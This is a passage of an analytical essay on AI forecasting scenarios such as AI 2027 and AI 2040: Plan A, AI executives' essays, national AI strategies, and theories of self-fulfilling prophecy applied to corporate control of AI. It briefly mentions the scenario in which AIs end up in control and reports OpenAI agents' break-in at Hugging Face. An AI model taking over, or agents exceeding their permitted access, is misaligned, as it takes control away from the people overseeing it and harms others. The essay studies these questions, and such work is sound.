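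Nobody seems to have surveyed readers on which lesson they took. Researchers could easily do this by asking people, before and after they read each ending, whether they support a pause and whether America should race China.

### Could the scenario bring itself about?

Sun put two versions of the self-fulfilling objection to Kokotajlo. One is that such stories will end up in training data and teach AI models that machines take over. Kokotajlo quickly dismissed this, saying that if a company's AI would seize power because it had read a story about it, the company has built the AI so badly that something else would go wrong anyway. He compared removing the stories to clearing raccoons out of a moon rocket, which you should do, but you still shouldn't board the rocket.

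He takes the other version more seriously, and said this worry "does keep me up at night a bit". Technology companies sometimes build what they read about, and he expects some to put AI 2027 in their investor pitches and to cite it, saying "But China!", when they cut corners on safety.

His first defence is that companies would find another excuse without his scenario. His second is that people need to know where AI is heading before they can steer away from it. He said he would feel silly telling everyone that the bus was heading for a cliff but that nobody should mention it, in case the driver accelerated.

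The two defences are in tension, since a text too weak to speed up the companies may also be too weak to slow them down. Both can hold only if the story affects some readers more than others. Companies have strong motives of their own, so a story may add little, while voters and officials may have no settled view for it to compete with. Vance does not fit this argument well, because he already had a view and kept it. Kokotajlo and his colleagues deny that they wanted to bring the scenario about, and there is little reason to doubt them, but it could still have effects they did not intend.

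More scenarios would weaken the impression that the future described in AI 2027 is the only possible one. The AI 2027 team offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Kokotajlo said that about 15 people entered and that most of their work was poor.

### The dates move out and back

When AI 2027 came out, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AI to match people at everything, but their medians, the dates by which they gave this an even chance of happening, ranged from 2028 to 2035. Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had been 2027 when the project began and had since moved to 2028. He admitted that they had kept 2027 partly because changing it would have been annoying.

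In November 2025, when Kokotajlo was giving a date of around 2030, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, complained that AI 2027 should change its name if its authors now expected a later date. The authors added a clarification to the foreword that month. In December, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their old model had. Some of the press took the later dates as a reprieve. In eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*, the policy researcher Andrea Castagna argued that nobody can simply drop a superintelligent computer into military or government structures.

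Krishnan was right that the title was misleading, since an official who saw only the title would have come away with a date the authors thought too early. But the revision was not a refutation, because the forecasts soon moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the point at which an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update moved the forecasts slightly earlier again. On 10 November 2026 the project announced in the title of a post that the intelligence explosion looked likely to happen "in 2027 After All".

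As of December 2026, the technical part of the scenario looks close to what has happened. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) estimates that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks they were given in October that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. In the scenario, OpenBrain keeps its best model in-house, and *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic also hold models far more powerful than their public ones.

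The political part of *AI 2027* has been less accurate. No company is months ahead in public, since OpenAI's best released model roughly ties with Anthropic's (Epoch AI, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026). The White House has a voluntary accord under which six companies will hire outside auditors, but no seat on a company's committee. *AI 2027* left out the courts as too slow, but California has now sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at Hugging Face (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, November 2026). All of this could change in 2027, but the errors so far are in the parts of the scenario with the least research behind them.

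### Plan A

On 9 July 2026 the group published a new scenario, AI 2040: Plan A, which it announced as "a recommendation, not a prediction." In it, the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

The central proposal is a slowdown that each country can verify. Axios reports that several companies in several countries would then scale up slowly and openly instead of racing in secret. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies should publish everything except the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that outsiders could "check the AI company's homework". Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the aim as roughly a decade of slower development, to allow time to solve alignment, the problem of making AI do what people intend.

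Semafor reported that accelerationists, who want AI to advance faster, had already criticised the idea. The scenario's writers also know that Congress is gridlocked, and Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending a good policy even if the audience probably wouldn't listen. A Senate subcommittee did invite the group to testify, and one member did so on 30 September.

The plan spreads power more widely than AI 2027 does, but companies would still build the most powerful AI. The main checks on any one company would be competition, published research and an agreement between two governments. Someone who read *Neuromancer* as a warning might ask what would stop the companies from cooperating against the public, and published research alone wouldn't stop them.

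### Scenarios that change who is in control

A set of scenarios can help readers think about who should control AI only if different people control it in different scenarios. In 2023, the UK Government Office for Science wrote five scenarios for 2030 that differed in ownership and access, among other things. In one, a big laboratory launches a service that it calls AGI. In another, called a "Wild West", many companies, states and criminals run moderately capable systems.

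| Scenario | Who has the strongest AI | What governments do | Who is in control at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | One American company and one Chinese one | Join the company's committee, then defer to its AI | The AIs |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | One merged American company | Close its rivals and share control of it | A committee of executives and officials |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Several companies in several countries | Agree on a slowdown and verify it | Spread across companies and countries |
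| UK, laboratory launches AGI | One big company | Struggle to keep up | Unsettled |
| UK, "Wild West" | Many companies, states and criminals | Struggle with fraud and crime | Nobody |

AI 2027's two endings differ in whether people slow down and whether the AI obeys them, but power is highly concentrated in both. Comparing them doesn't show what would happen if several companies reached superintelligence together. Plan A spreads power out, but it also delays superintelligence by ten years, so readers can't tell which change makes the outcome better. The UK scenarios have a similar problem, because the AI's capability and safety change along with its owners.

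Two later posts by the AI Futures Project fill some of the gaps. One, from January 2026, is about several superhuman AIs competing for control. The other, from October 2025, describes how the head of an AI company could quietly take over the world, which the group says "didn't quite happen" in AI 2027. That is the closest the group has come to the corporate-run future of cyberpunk. It would make a useful third ending, which could start from the same committee vote, keep the AI obedient and change only whether the executives, the president or Congress has final authority over it.

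## How AI companies and governments describe the future they want

*AI 2027* came from writers outside the big AI companies who hoped that most of it would never happen. The heads of those companies also publish accounts of the future, but they describe a world they want. Jasanoff's concept of a sociotechnical imaginary fits these accounts much better than it fits a cyberpunk novel, because company heads have the money, staff and computers to act on them. Governments similarly describe the future they want in their national AI strategies.

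### Two essays from the autumn of 2024

On 23 September 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI posted the essay "The Intelligence Age" on his personal website. VentureBeat quoted his hope that AI would help with "fixing the climate, establishing a space colony, and the discovery of all physics". *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just ‘a few thousand days’* (Morris, 2024) highlighted his guess at when superintelligence might arrive.

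Weeks later Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, published *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about ten times as long. It describes what the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI" might bring if everything went right, including an end to most cancer, a human lifespan of 150 years and a world in which democracies have the upper hand.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, compared the two essays using critical discourse analysis, which studies how wording and omissions make a social arrangement look natural. Barkett read each essay closely, then looked for features that appeared in both despite their differences in length and tone. Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, and their companies approach risk differently, so a shared feature is less likely to come from one man's personality. Barkett found four such features and concluded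 that they come at least partly from the position the two companies occupy.

### Four shared moves

Barkett describes a self-exemption move, in which a writer rejects the role of prophet and then takes it up. Before forecasting the end of most disease, Amodei explains why he had avoided talking about AI's benefits. He doesn't want to sound like a propagandist, and he dislikes it when AI leaders talk "like a prophet leading their people to salvation".

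Barkett sensibly distinguishes self-exemption from ordinary caution by asking whether the caution narrows the claims that follow. But Amodei passes that test at least twice. He doubts that AI could deliver 100 years of biological progress in one year, because experiments take time however clever the scientist is. He also sees "no strong reason to believe AI will preferentially or structurally advance democracy". The charge of self-exemption fits his chapters on medicine better than his chapter on government.

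Both men also make the arrival of AGI look like a stage of history instead of the result of decisions. Altman's essay moves from the Stone Age through the Agricultural and Industrial Ages to the Intelligence Age, and sums up the research behind it as "deep learning worked". Barkett points out that this leaves out the rival research programmes and the enormous investments. Amodei writes more directly that the basic development of AI "seems inevitable" because market forces drive it, but adds that the risks are not predetermined. A reader who accepts both statements will think that governments can influence how AI turns out but not whether companies build it.

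Barkett calls it qualified acknowledgment when a writer concedes a risk and quickly moves on. Altman admits that the Intelligence Age "will not be an entirely positive story", but says the upside is so great that people owe it to themselves to work out how to handle the risks. According to heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"*, he also warned that if AI stays scarce, people may fight wars over it and the rich may keep it for themselves, so Barkett is not quite right to call the first admission his single concession to risk. Altman's remedy is cheaper computing power and more chips and energy, all of which his own company needs.

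The last move Barkett identifies, implicit indispensability, makes a company seem necessary to the future without presenting it as a business. Altman's "we" can mean humanity or OpenAI, as when he writes that "we have figured out how to melt sand" and turn it into chips. Neither Altman nor Amodei discusses revenue, investors or competitors. Barkett says that Anthropic appears only twice in Amodei's essay. Amodei names it four times, once in the acknowledgments, but the miscount barely affects Barkett's point.

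Barkett's theory has a more serious problem with a passage he doesn't quote, in which Amodei writes, "I think it's dangerous to view companies as unilaterally shaping the world". This is the closest Amodei comes in the essay to rejecting a corporate-run future. Barkett could call it another self-exemption, but if every disclaimer counts as evidence for the theory, nothing Amodei could have written would count against it.

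### Is it a sales pitch?

A simpler explanation is that the essays are signals to investors and regulators. Talk of inevitability supports a company's valuation, and talk of curing disease makes strict regulation less likely. In *An AI Call to Arms*, Siegler wondered whether Altman had timed his essay to help a funding round of more than $6 billion, among other possible motives. The Algorithmic Bridge also interpreted the essay partly as a message to investors. OpenAI announced $6.6 billion in new funding nine days after the essay appeared.

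Barkett thinks this account is partly right but takes too much for granted. Barkett argues that a chief executive who writes about the fate of civilisation promotes existing interests but also helps to create the role of steward of humanity's technological future, and then speaks in that role. If so, stricter disclosure rules would not solve the problem. Barkett adds that rivals usually have reason to sound different, so a deep similarity suggests a shared cause, but concedes that companies in a young industry may gain by telling the same story.

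This reply shows only that the essays could be creating authority. Whether they are depends on readers, and Barkett says the study has no evidence about them. Ars Technica's *What the heck is wrong with our AI overlords?* (2026) reports that nearly 600,000 people read a later Altman essay, "The Gentle Singularity", and compares such statements to a teenager's first science fiction novel. The essay was widely read, but it did not persuade everyone who read it.

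Barkett also limits the claim to safety-minded frontier companies that address policymakers and talk about the fate of civilisation. Only OpenAI and Anthropic fit that description, and Barkett studied both, so there is no third company to test the claim on.

Vinge and Kurzweil also used the language of inevitability in 1993 and 2001, before these companies existed, so Altman and Amodei could have taken it from the singularity tradition regardless of their companies' position. Researchers could test this by removing the names from essays by AI executives, academics and futurists, and asking coders to look for the four moves in each. If the futurists used them as often as the executives did, that would count against Barkett's explanation.

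### What they take from science fiction, and what they reject

Amodei says he wants to avoid the "sci-fi" baggage of uploaded minds, space exploration and "general cyberpunk vibes". He objects that this style brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable and puts most people off, though he doesn't claim that the technologies are impossible. He also rejects the idea of a sudden singularity, in which superior intelligence transforms the world within days, because intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust".

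Amodei nevertheless draws often on fiction and poetry. His title comes from Richard Brautigan's 1967 poem about people living in nature under the care of machines, which some readers take as ironic. On how people might earn a living after AI takes over most work, he suggests that the economy might run on "Whuffie points", the reputation scores from the cruel society in Cory Doctorow's first novel, though he says all his suggestions have "tons of possible problems". In a footnote he admits to breaking his own rule not to make the essay about science fiction, and explains that few other sources offer such "expansive thought experiments about the future".

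Amodei's main example is Iain M. Banks's *The Player of Games*, in which a man from the Culture travels to a cruel empire that chooses its ruler through an elaborate game, and beats the emperor. Amodei takes this to show that fairness and cooperation are a winning strategy. He leaves out the Minds, the AIs that run the Culture, and its secret service, which manipulated the player into going because it wanted the empire to fall. The novel supports his point about values, but it also shows unelected machines secretly overthrowing a foreign government. Amodei's own plan relies on people instead, with a coalition of democracies in the lead.

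Amodei calls this plan an "entente strategy". The coalition would secure the supply of chips, keep them from its adversaries and use AI to gain military superiority. It would then share AI's benefits with countries that supported it, much as the United States shared nuclear technology under "Atoms for Peace". But the American government owned the nuclear technology it offered in 1953, whereas under Amodei's plan governments would share the benefits of something private companies had built.

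Altman takes vocabulary for his 2025 blog posts from singularity stories, though he names no novels. In "The Gentle Singularity", Altman (2025) writes, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He then makes the event sound ordinary, saying that wonders soon become routine and people still swim in lakes. Vinge's singularity ended the human era, whereas in Altman's version nearly everyone gets cheap AI and carries on. He also promises "intelligence too cheap to meter", which echoes a 1954 promise about electricity by Lewis Strauss, who chaired the US Atomic Energy Commission.

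### The later essays

Both men still use the language of inevitability. In January 2026 Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called the arrival of powerful AI "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable". The essay starts from a scene in *Contact*, the film of Carl Sagan's novel, in which an astronomer says she would ask aliens how they survived their technological adolescence. Altman wrote in 2025 that progress was "one smooth curve".

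"The Intelligence Age" leaves out OpenAI's commercial interest, but Altman's later posts make it plain. In February 2025 he added a footnote to reassure readers about the company's agreement with Microsoft. That September he proposed a factory that could produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week, and wrote that more computing power was "the literal key to increasing revenue". Implying that the company is indispensable without saying so therefore looks like a feature of one kind of essay, not something the company's position forces on its chief executive.

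The danger Altman warns about has also changed. In a July 2024 newspaper article, quoted in Fortune (2024), he described a choice between AI led by the United States and its allies and AI led by authoritarians, and wrote, "There is no third option". By June 2025 he was writing that superintelligence should not be too concentrated "with any person, company, or country". In *Our principles*, published in April 2026, Altman (2026) wrote that a good outcome was "not guaranteed" and depended on who held power. An AI company's statement of principles now includes the fear at the centre of cyberpunk, that a few companies will end up with all the power.

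He may not have got it from cyberpunk. OpenAI had already promised in its 2018 charter not to help anyone concentrate power unduly, and critics had been accusing the company of doing so for years. Euronews (2026) compared the charter, which said that the company's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", with the new principles, which put more weight on society learning to cope with each new level of AI.

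The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles that double as justification* points out that Altman's new principles offer a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and everyone having access to it, but leave out a market with many competing providers. Under his plan, people would have AGI, and OpenAI could still be its supplier. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a blog post written after a conversation with Altman, raises a similar doubt. It compares AI with revolutions that end in authoritarian rule, and warns that people may not reach a decentralised future "via centralized means". Its title comes from the same Brautigan poem as Amodei's.

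The strongest evidence against Barkett's reading is *Built for broad benefit*, a June 2026 post by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They want an international organisation that would let the world coordinate on "slowing frontier development when needed", and they write that people, institutions and societies should shape the future, "not only" the companies. An organisation with that power could bind OpenAI, so this is a bigger concession than any in "The Intelligence Age". But they propose no date, membership or legal powers for the organisation, and they plan to build an automated AI researcher without waiting for it to exist.

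Altman's support for outside control has also varied with the political climate. In May 2023 he suggested to the US Senate that an agency license the most powerful models. Two years later, under a president who opposed such rules, he told senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. The signalling account predicts this kind of shift, but the claim that AGI is coming has hardly changed over the same period, which fits Barkett's account better.

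In his 2026 essay, Amodei also asks for regulation, including strict export controls on chips and legal limits on surveillance that uses AI. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Export controls mostly restrict other people, so Anthropic's 2025 endorsement of SB 53, the California law that requires large AI developers to publish their safety plans, is better evidence that the company accepts outside rules, though the law is fairly light.

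These visions are still closer to what Hilgartner calls a vanguard vision, held by a small group, than to a full imaginary, which is widely shared and built into institutions. OpenAI has started to build its vision into institutions, and OpenAI (2026) presents Altman's five principles as the basis of its public policy agenda. But nobody has shown that the wider public shares that vision, and most Americans in the Bryson Gillette survey wanted AI to develop slowly under heavy regulation.

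### Governments use the same language

Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach (2022) compared AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) summarises their results. All four governments presented AI as inevitable, disruptive, necessary to society and the latest step in a long history of technical progress. They also argued that an uncertain future called for state leadership. Their visions differed in culture, politics and economics. Bareis and Katzenbach think such visions can lock a country into pursuing them, because it needs returns on its investments and has to keep its promises.

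Governments were calling AI inevitable at least two years before Altman and Amodei wrote their essays, which is another reason to doubt that the habit comes from the special position of two companies. Governments have their own motive, since a minister who calls AI inevitable doesn't have to defend the decision to pay for it. Parliaments could have made different choices about China's 2017 plan to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and about the €1.5 billion that France and the €3 billion that Germany promised for AI in 2018.

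Oldenburg and Papyshev compared how three manifestos about AI risk describe the future, the social order, the role of science and people's power to change course. *The Problem* (2025) is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that superintelligence could kill everyone. "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023) is by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The third is a 2022 statement of research philosophy by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies the harm AI does to marginalised people. Oldenburg and Papyshev conclude that all three are deterministic, because each treats the future as settled unless people adopt the remedy it proposes.

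The study applies the term too broadly. Anyone who warns that something will happen unless we act must believe that people can act. MIRI wants governments to agree on an off switch, and DAIR insists that refusing to build a system is a legitimate choice. Andreessen fits the term best, because he treats markets and technology as the only way to prosperity. The study also uses only one text for each camp, so it can't show how typical these views are.

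Oldenburg and Papyshev then look for determinism in state policy. They criticise the European Union's AI Act for sorting systems into fixed risk categories, though the act lets the European Commission add to its list of high-risk uses. They also discuss President Biden's 2023 order, which set reporting duties for models trained with more than a certain amount of computation, and President Trump's 2025 order, which treats AI as a race for American leadership. They say they don't know whether such ideas reach policymakers through lobbying, the media or some other route. Their study shows that the policies resemble the manifestos, but it does not show the influence its title suggests.

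### Ruler, sponsor or customer

The texts differ more over the role of the state than over whether AI is coming.

| Text | Who builds powerful AI | What the state does |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace* | Companies, in close cooperation with democracies | Leads abroad; uses AI in public services at home |
| Altman and Pachocki | Companies | Works with other states, through a body that could slow the companies |
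| The four national strategies | Mainly companies and research institutes | Pays, plans and encourages |
| Andreessen's manifesto | Private entrepreneurs | Gets in the way |
| MIRI's *The Problem* | Nobody, unless it is safe | Stops development, with other states |
| DAIR's research philosophy | Researchers, together with the communities affected | Has no leading part |

Barkett understates the state's role in Amodei's essay by describing it as mainly a military instrument for companies to align with their own interests. Amodei wants democracies to "set the terms by which powerful AI is brought into the world". At home, though, his state is mostly a customer for AI, which would help it deliver benefits, collect taxes and make court decisions fairer. Regulators appear mainly as a source of delay in clinical trials and nuclear power. He doesn't explain in the essay who would check the companies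 if they became too close to their own government, which is how power becomes concentrated in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*.

None of these writers proposes that a company should rule with its own police and courts, as companies do in cyberpunk, or that a democratic government should build and own the most powerful AI, as the United States did with the atomic bomb. Altman and Amodei treat private development as the starting point and argue only about the conditions.

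In August 2026 OpenAI's new Strategic Futures team launched a blog, named after Altman's essay, that asks broader constitutional questions. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Ball (2026) writes that the team wants to know "how should free society be restructured" to preserve individual rights, and stresses that each post gives only its author's views. He opens with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can hold back "the encroaching spirit of power". Madison was writing about the branches of a government, and he wanted each to have the means to resist the others. A reader could fairly ask what means a legislature would have to resist OpenAI.

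## Whether expecting corporate control helps bring it about

A legislature that believes it can't resist OpenAI probably won't look for ways to do so. Ten years later, its members could point to the company's power and say they had been right. An outside observer couldn't tell whether resistance would have failed anyway or whether the company became so powerful because nobody tried to resist it.

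### The run on the Last National Bank

The American sociologist Robert K. Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" and illustrated it with an invented bank in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948). In his example, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is sound, but one Wednesday a rumour spreads that it can't pay its depositors. Some of them queue to take out their money, which frightens others into joining the queue. No bank keeps all its deposits in cash, so by the end of Thursday the Last National really can't pay.

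Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that leads people to behave in a new way, which then makes the false idea come true. A prediction that a bank will collapse fits this definition only if the bank was sound when the prediction was made. If the bank had already lost its depositors' money, the prediction was a good forecast. The bank closes in both cases and the person who predicted it feels vindicated, which is why Merton wrote of "a reign of error".

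Merton's main subject was race. After the First World War, white trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions because they believed Black workers broke strikes. Thousands of Black workers, shut out of union jobs, then took work from employers whose staff were on strike, which seemed to prove the unionists right. Merton reported that Black strikebreakers had virtually disappeared from industries where unions had since admitted Black workers. This is much better evidence than the bank story because it shows what happened after unions dropped the rule that the belief had produced. The nearest equivalent for AI would be a state setting up a well-funded public laboratory despite the common view that only companies can do the work.

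Merton also mentions two nations that each believe war is inevitable. Each arms to defend itself, the other sees a threat and arms further, and the preparations help cause the war. An AI race could work the same way, with everyone racing because they expect the others to, even if nobody wants a race.

### An equation that traders helped to make true

An option is a contract that allows, but doesn't require, its holder to buy or sell something, such as a block of shares, at a fixed price up to a certain date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (son of the sociologist Robert K. Merton) published a method for pricing options. The Chicago Board Options Exchange opened the same year.

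Donald MacKenzie, a sociologist at Edinburgh University, found in *An Equation and Its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) that option prices in Chicago at first differed from the ones the equation gave. By the second half of the 1970s the gap was too small to matter economically, partly because traders were using the equation. Black sold them sheets of theoretical prices. Traders bought options priced below the sheets and sold ones priced above them, which moved real prices towards the theoretical ones.

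The equation also helped create the conditions it assumed. For example, it assumed that people could buy shares entirely with borrowed money, which an American rule forbade. Regulators later let options dealers do this if their holdings stayed close to the ratio calculated from the equation. Options had also looked uncomfortably like gambling, but the exchange's lawyer told MacKenzie that he never heard the word "gambling" again once regulators saw options as "efficient pricing".

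MacKenzie calls this performativity, meaning that a description or model can change the thing it describes. In *An Engine, Not a Camera* (2006), he grades it by how much using a model changes what it describes. The third column below applies his grades to the expectation that companies will control AI.

| MacKenzie's term | What has to happen | The equivalent for corporate control of AI |
|---|---|---|
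| Generic performativity | People outside universities use the model | Officials assume company control when they make plans |
| Effective performativity | Using the model makes a difference | Officials drop plans for a public laboratory because of that assumption |
| Barnesian performativity | Using the model makes the world more like it | Companies gain control they would otherwise have lacked |
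| Counterperformativity | Using the model makes the world less like it | Companies lose control because people planned on their having it |

(Barry Barnes, the sociologist in the third row, studied beliefs that a group makes true by sharing them. A metal disk is money as long as everyone treats it as money.)

Generic performativity, the use of a theory in practice, is easy to find but is weak evidence that the theory affected the outcome. MacKenzie warns that such use may be "an empty gloss" on a process that would have come out the same without it. For example, a founder who quotes Iain M. Banks while building rockets might have built them without reading Banks.

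He also denies that people can make just any model true by believing in it. Suppose Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published option prices that were half what they should have been. Traders who sold at those prices would have steadily lost money to others, and the mistake wouldn't have lasted. An expectation about AI runs into similar limits if acting on it keeps costing people money.

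MacKenzie's most useful point for AI governance is that a model can have effects without people believing in it. Once a bank has written an equation into its software and procedures, the equation affects people who doubt it or have never heard of it. In the same way, a government could write purchasing rules on the assumption that private firms will supply all advanced AI. Officials who followed those rules would help bring about that future, even if they had never read a novel about megacorporations.

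Scholars disagree about how much the options equation changed the market. Mixon (2009) argues that the new exchanges directly caused the boom in options trading, while the equation helped by refining what traders were already doing. *On Performativity* (2017) goes further and argues that the model never became self-fulfilling, because the crash of 1987 showed that the market had never fitted the theory behind it. Economists haven't settled the question even with the Chicago exchange's own records of individual trades, and nobody has evidence that good about whether novels influence governments.

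### Models and warnings that undo themselves

In the 1980s many large investors limited their losses with portfolio insurance, a strategy that drew on the options equation. It required them to sell share-index futures, which are contracts to trade at a set price on a later date, whenever share prices fell. This was sensible for one investor, but when many did it, their selling pushed prices down further.

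On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones index lost 22.6% in a day, and the main share-index futures in Chicago lost 29%. MacKenzie thinks the crash was probably made worse by portfolio insurance, a trading strategy based on the Black-Scholes option-pricing equation. If prices moved in the fairly regular random way the equation assumes, the fall in futures had a probability of about one in 10^160. Option prices have fitted the equation less well ever since. In *Counterperformativity*, MacKenzie and Bamford use the title word for cases like this, in which the use of a model "actively undermines the postulates of the model".

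A self-defeating prophecy also makes itself wrong, but by changing what people set out to do. Merton mentions it only in a footnote, as the "suicidal prophecy", which alters behaviour so much that it fails to come true. The investors of 1987 trusted their model, whereas people who heed a warning are trying to prove it wrong, as its author hopes they will.

When people heed a warning and prevent the harm, there tends to be little evidence left that the warning was right. In the late 1990s engineers warned that many computers would misread the year 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, very little went wrong, and people have argued ever since about whether the warning was necessary. Similarly, if *Neuromancer* had persuaded a generation of voters to keep technology companies small, critics would now call its picture of corporate power a poor forecast.

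The same warning can also lead some readers to help bring about what it warns against. Daniel Kokotajlo feared that AI 2027 might have this effect if companies cited it as a reason to hurry.

### The claim in five premises

The claim that fiction about corporate rule helps to bring it about needs all of the following to be true.

1. Fiction presents corporate rule as the default future.
2. Influential people come to expect that future because of the fiction.
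3. They act differently because they expect it.
4. What they do makes companies stronger.
5. Without the belief, companies would have ended up with less control.

The last premise is Merton's condition that the belief starts out false. Even if each of the five premises had an 80% chance of being true, given that the ones before it are true, the whole claim would have about a one in three chance.

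The worry that stories in an AI's training data will teach it to seize power, which Kokotajlo dismissed, concerns a different feedback loop. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, May 2026) found that training older Claude models on stories of AIs behaving well helped improve their conduct, so stories about treacherous machines might plausibly worsen it. But that effect wouldn't depend on what anyone believes. The finding also concerns how an AI acts rather than who owns it, and a single company could own even a perfectly obedient AI.

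The premise about fiction is true of cyberpunk at most, and cyberpunk writers took much of their picture of company rule from the world around them. This borrowing doesn't make the premise false, because fiction drawn from real life can still persuade readers. But someone who had never read a novel could get the same expectation of company rule from a newspaper.

Influential people seem to expect companies to gain power, as a Council on Foreign Relations survey of experts found, but there is no sign that they learned this from fiction. Neither the founders' reading nor JD Vance's remarks about AI 2027 is a clear case of fiction creating that expectation.

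There is a good argument that expecting corporate control changes what people do, but very little data. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that the industry uses talk of AGI to make its path look inevitable and quell questions about it. That would explain why executives talk this way, but it doesn't show that their listeners behave differently as a result. Business interest is a strong rival explanation. An official may drop a bill because donors and lobbyists oppose it, and would have done so whatever the official thought about the future.

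People who act on the expectation of corporate control may not help bring it about. Merton's example of a bank run is a poor guide here, because depositors who fear a bank will fail can only hurt it by withdrawing their money, whereas legislators who fear corporate control can try to prevent it. Nobody knows whether people with power more often give up or resist.

### What chips, data and talent explain

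The strongest argument against the fifth premise is that a few companies would control AI even if nobody had ever written a cyberpunk novel. The AI Now Institute makes most of the economic case. From around 2012, it became clear that existing methods gave much better results with more data and computing power. Companies that already had both, and the cash to hire scarce researchers, pulled ahead and bought or edged out competitors. In 2025 the institute listed the main players as Microsoft, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, and noted that Microsoft backed OpenAI while Amazon and Google backed Anthropic.

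The sums have grown since then. *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (Fortune, October 2026) puts the combined 2026 spending plans of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta at up to $740 billion, more than twice the inflation-adjusted cost of the Apollo programme. No university or small company can compete with that, whether or not fiction has persuaded people to expect corporate control.

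Costs explain why few organisations can build the most powerful AI, but not why those organisations are private. The US government spends around $7 trillion a year and could match those four companies if Congress chose to. It paid for the atomic bomb and Apollo, and it could have owned an AI laboratory in the same way. Americans have long had reasons to leave such projects to the market, including ideology, distrust of government and industry lobbying, and most of these have nothing to do with fiction. Still, belief could affect private ownership more than any other part of the outcome, because the obstacle to a public laboratory is that hardly anyone in Congress proposes one.

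The institute rejects the idea that corporate control is inevitable and cites the government's antitrust cases against Google and Meta as proof that the outcome can change. That now looks too hopeful, since Google kept its Chrome browser and Meta won its case in November 2025. The institute also called AI a bubble and saw no profitable uses ahead. Investors have disagreed so far, valuing Anthropic at $61.5 billion in early 2025 and at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading, according to *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (Associated Press, November 2026).

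### A legislator who expects to lose

Pessimism could still matter, as an invented example shows. A legislator is deciding whether to back a bill that would put the most powerful AI models under a public regulator. Backing the bill is worth 10 to the legislator if it passes, because of credit with voters and a result to be proud of, and −2 if it fails, because of wasted time and annoyed donors. Staying out is worth 0.

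If p is the chance that the bill passes, the expected gain from backing it is 10p − 2(1 − p), or 12p − 2. This is positive only if p is more than one in six, or about 17%.

| Believed chance of passage | Expected gain from backing the bill |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0 |
| 20% | 0.4 |
| 15% | −0.2 |
| 10% | −0.8 |

Suppose this legislator sits in a chamber of 100 members, where a bill needs 51 votes. Thirty members will always back the bill, 30 never will, and the other 40 face the stakes above. If those 40 think the bill has a 25% chance, they all back it and it passes with 70 votes. If they think it has a 10% chance, none of them do and it fails with 30. Their values and donors are the same in both cases. After the defeat, they will say 10% was about right and use that figure next time. This fits Merton's definition, because the bill would have passed if they had put its chances at 25%.

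Members' beliefs about whether the bill will pass decide the outcome only because the chamber is evenly balanced. If 55 members firmly support the bill or 55 firmly oppose it, the others' expectations make no difference. Lobbying can therefore make those beliefs irrelevant by turning enough undecided members into firm opponents.

The example also suggests how much fiction could affect a vote. Suppose years of cyberpunk lowered everyone's estimate by five points, a generous assumption given the small effects found in audience experiments. A member who would have said 20% now says 15% and drops the bill. A member who would have said 40% still backs it, and one who would have said 10% would not have backed it anyway. Only members who start between 17% and 22% change sides. That could change the result of a close vote, but not of most votes.

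### What would break the loop

Merton doubted that persuasion alone could break such a loop, and he cited bank suspensions as evidence. An average of 635 American banks a year suspended operations in the 1920s, and 2,276 a year in the four years around the crash of 1929. After the government began insuring deposits and passed other banking laws, the average fell to 28 a year for the next twelve years. Some of that drop came from the recovery, and many of the weakest banks had already closed. But insurance clearly removed the reason to run, because depositors would get their money back even if their bank failed and so didn't have to believe it was sound.

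The legislative equivalent is to make backing a failed bill less damaging. If the loss falls from 2 to 1, the threshold for supporting the bill drops from a one in six chance of passage to one in eleven, or about 9%. A member who gives the bill only a 10% chance would then expect to gain 0.1 by supporting it. Party leaders could reduce the loss by protecting members who take the risk, and having a sponsor from each party would give donors less reason to punish supporters.

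Members could also sign a pledge that binds them only if 51 of them sign, so that nobody who signs is left backing a loser. American states have done this with the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact, an agreement on how to choose the president that takes effect only once its member states hold a majority of electoral votes. Even a published head count might be enough if each of the 40 undecided members is pessimistic mainly about the other 39.

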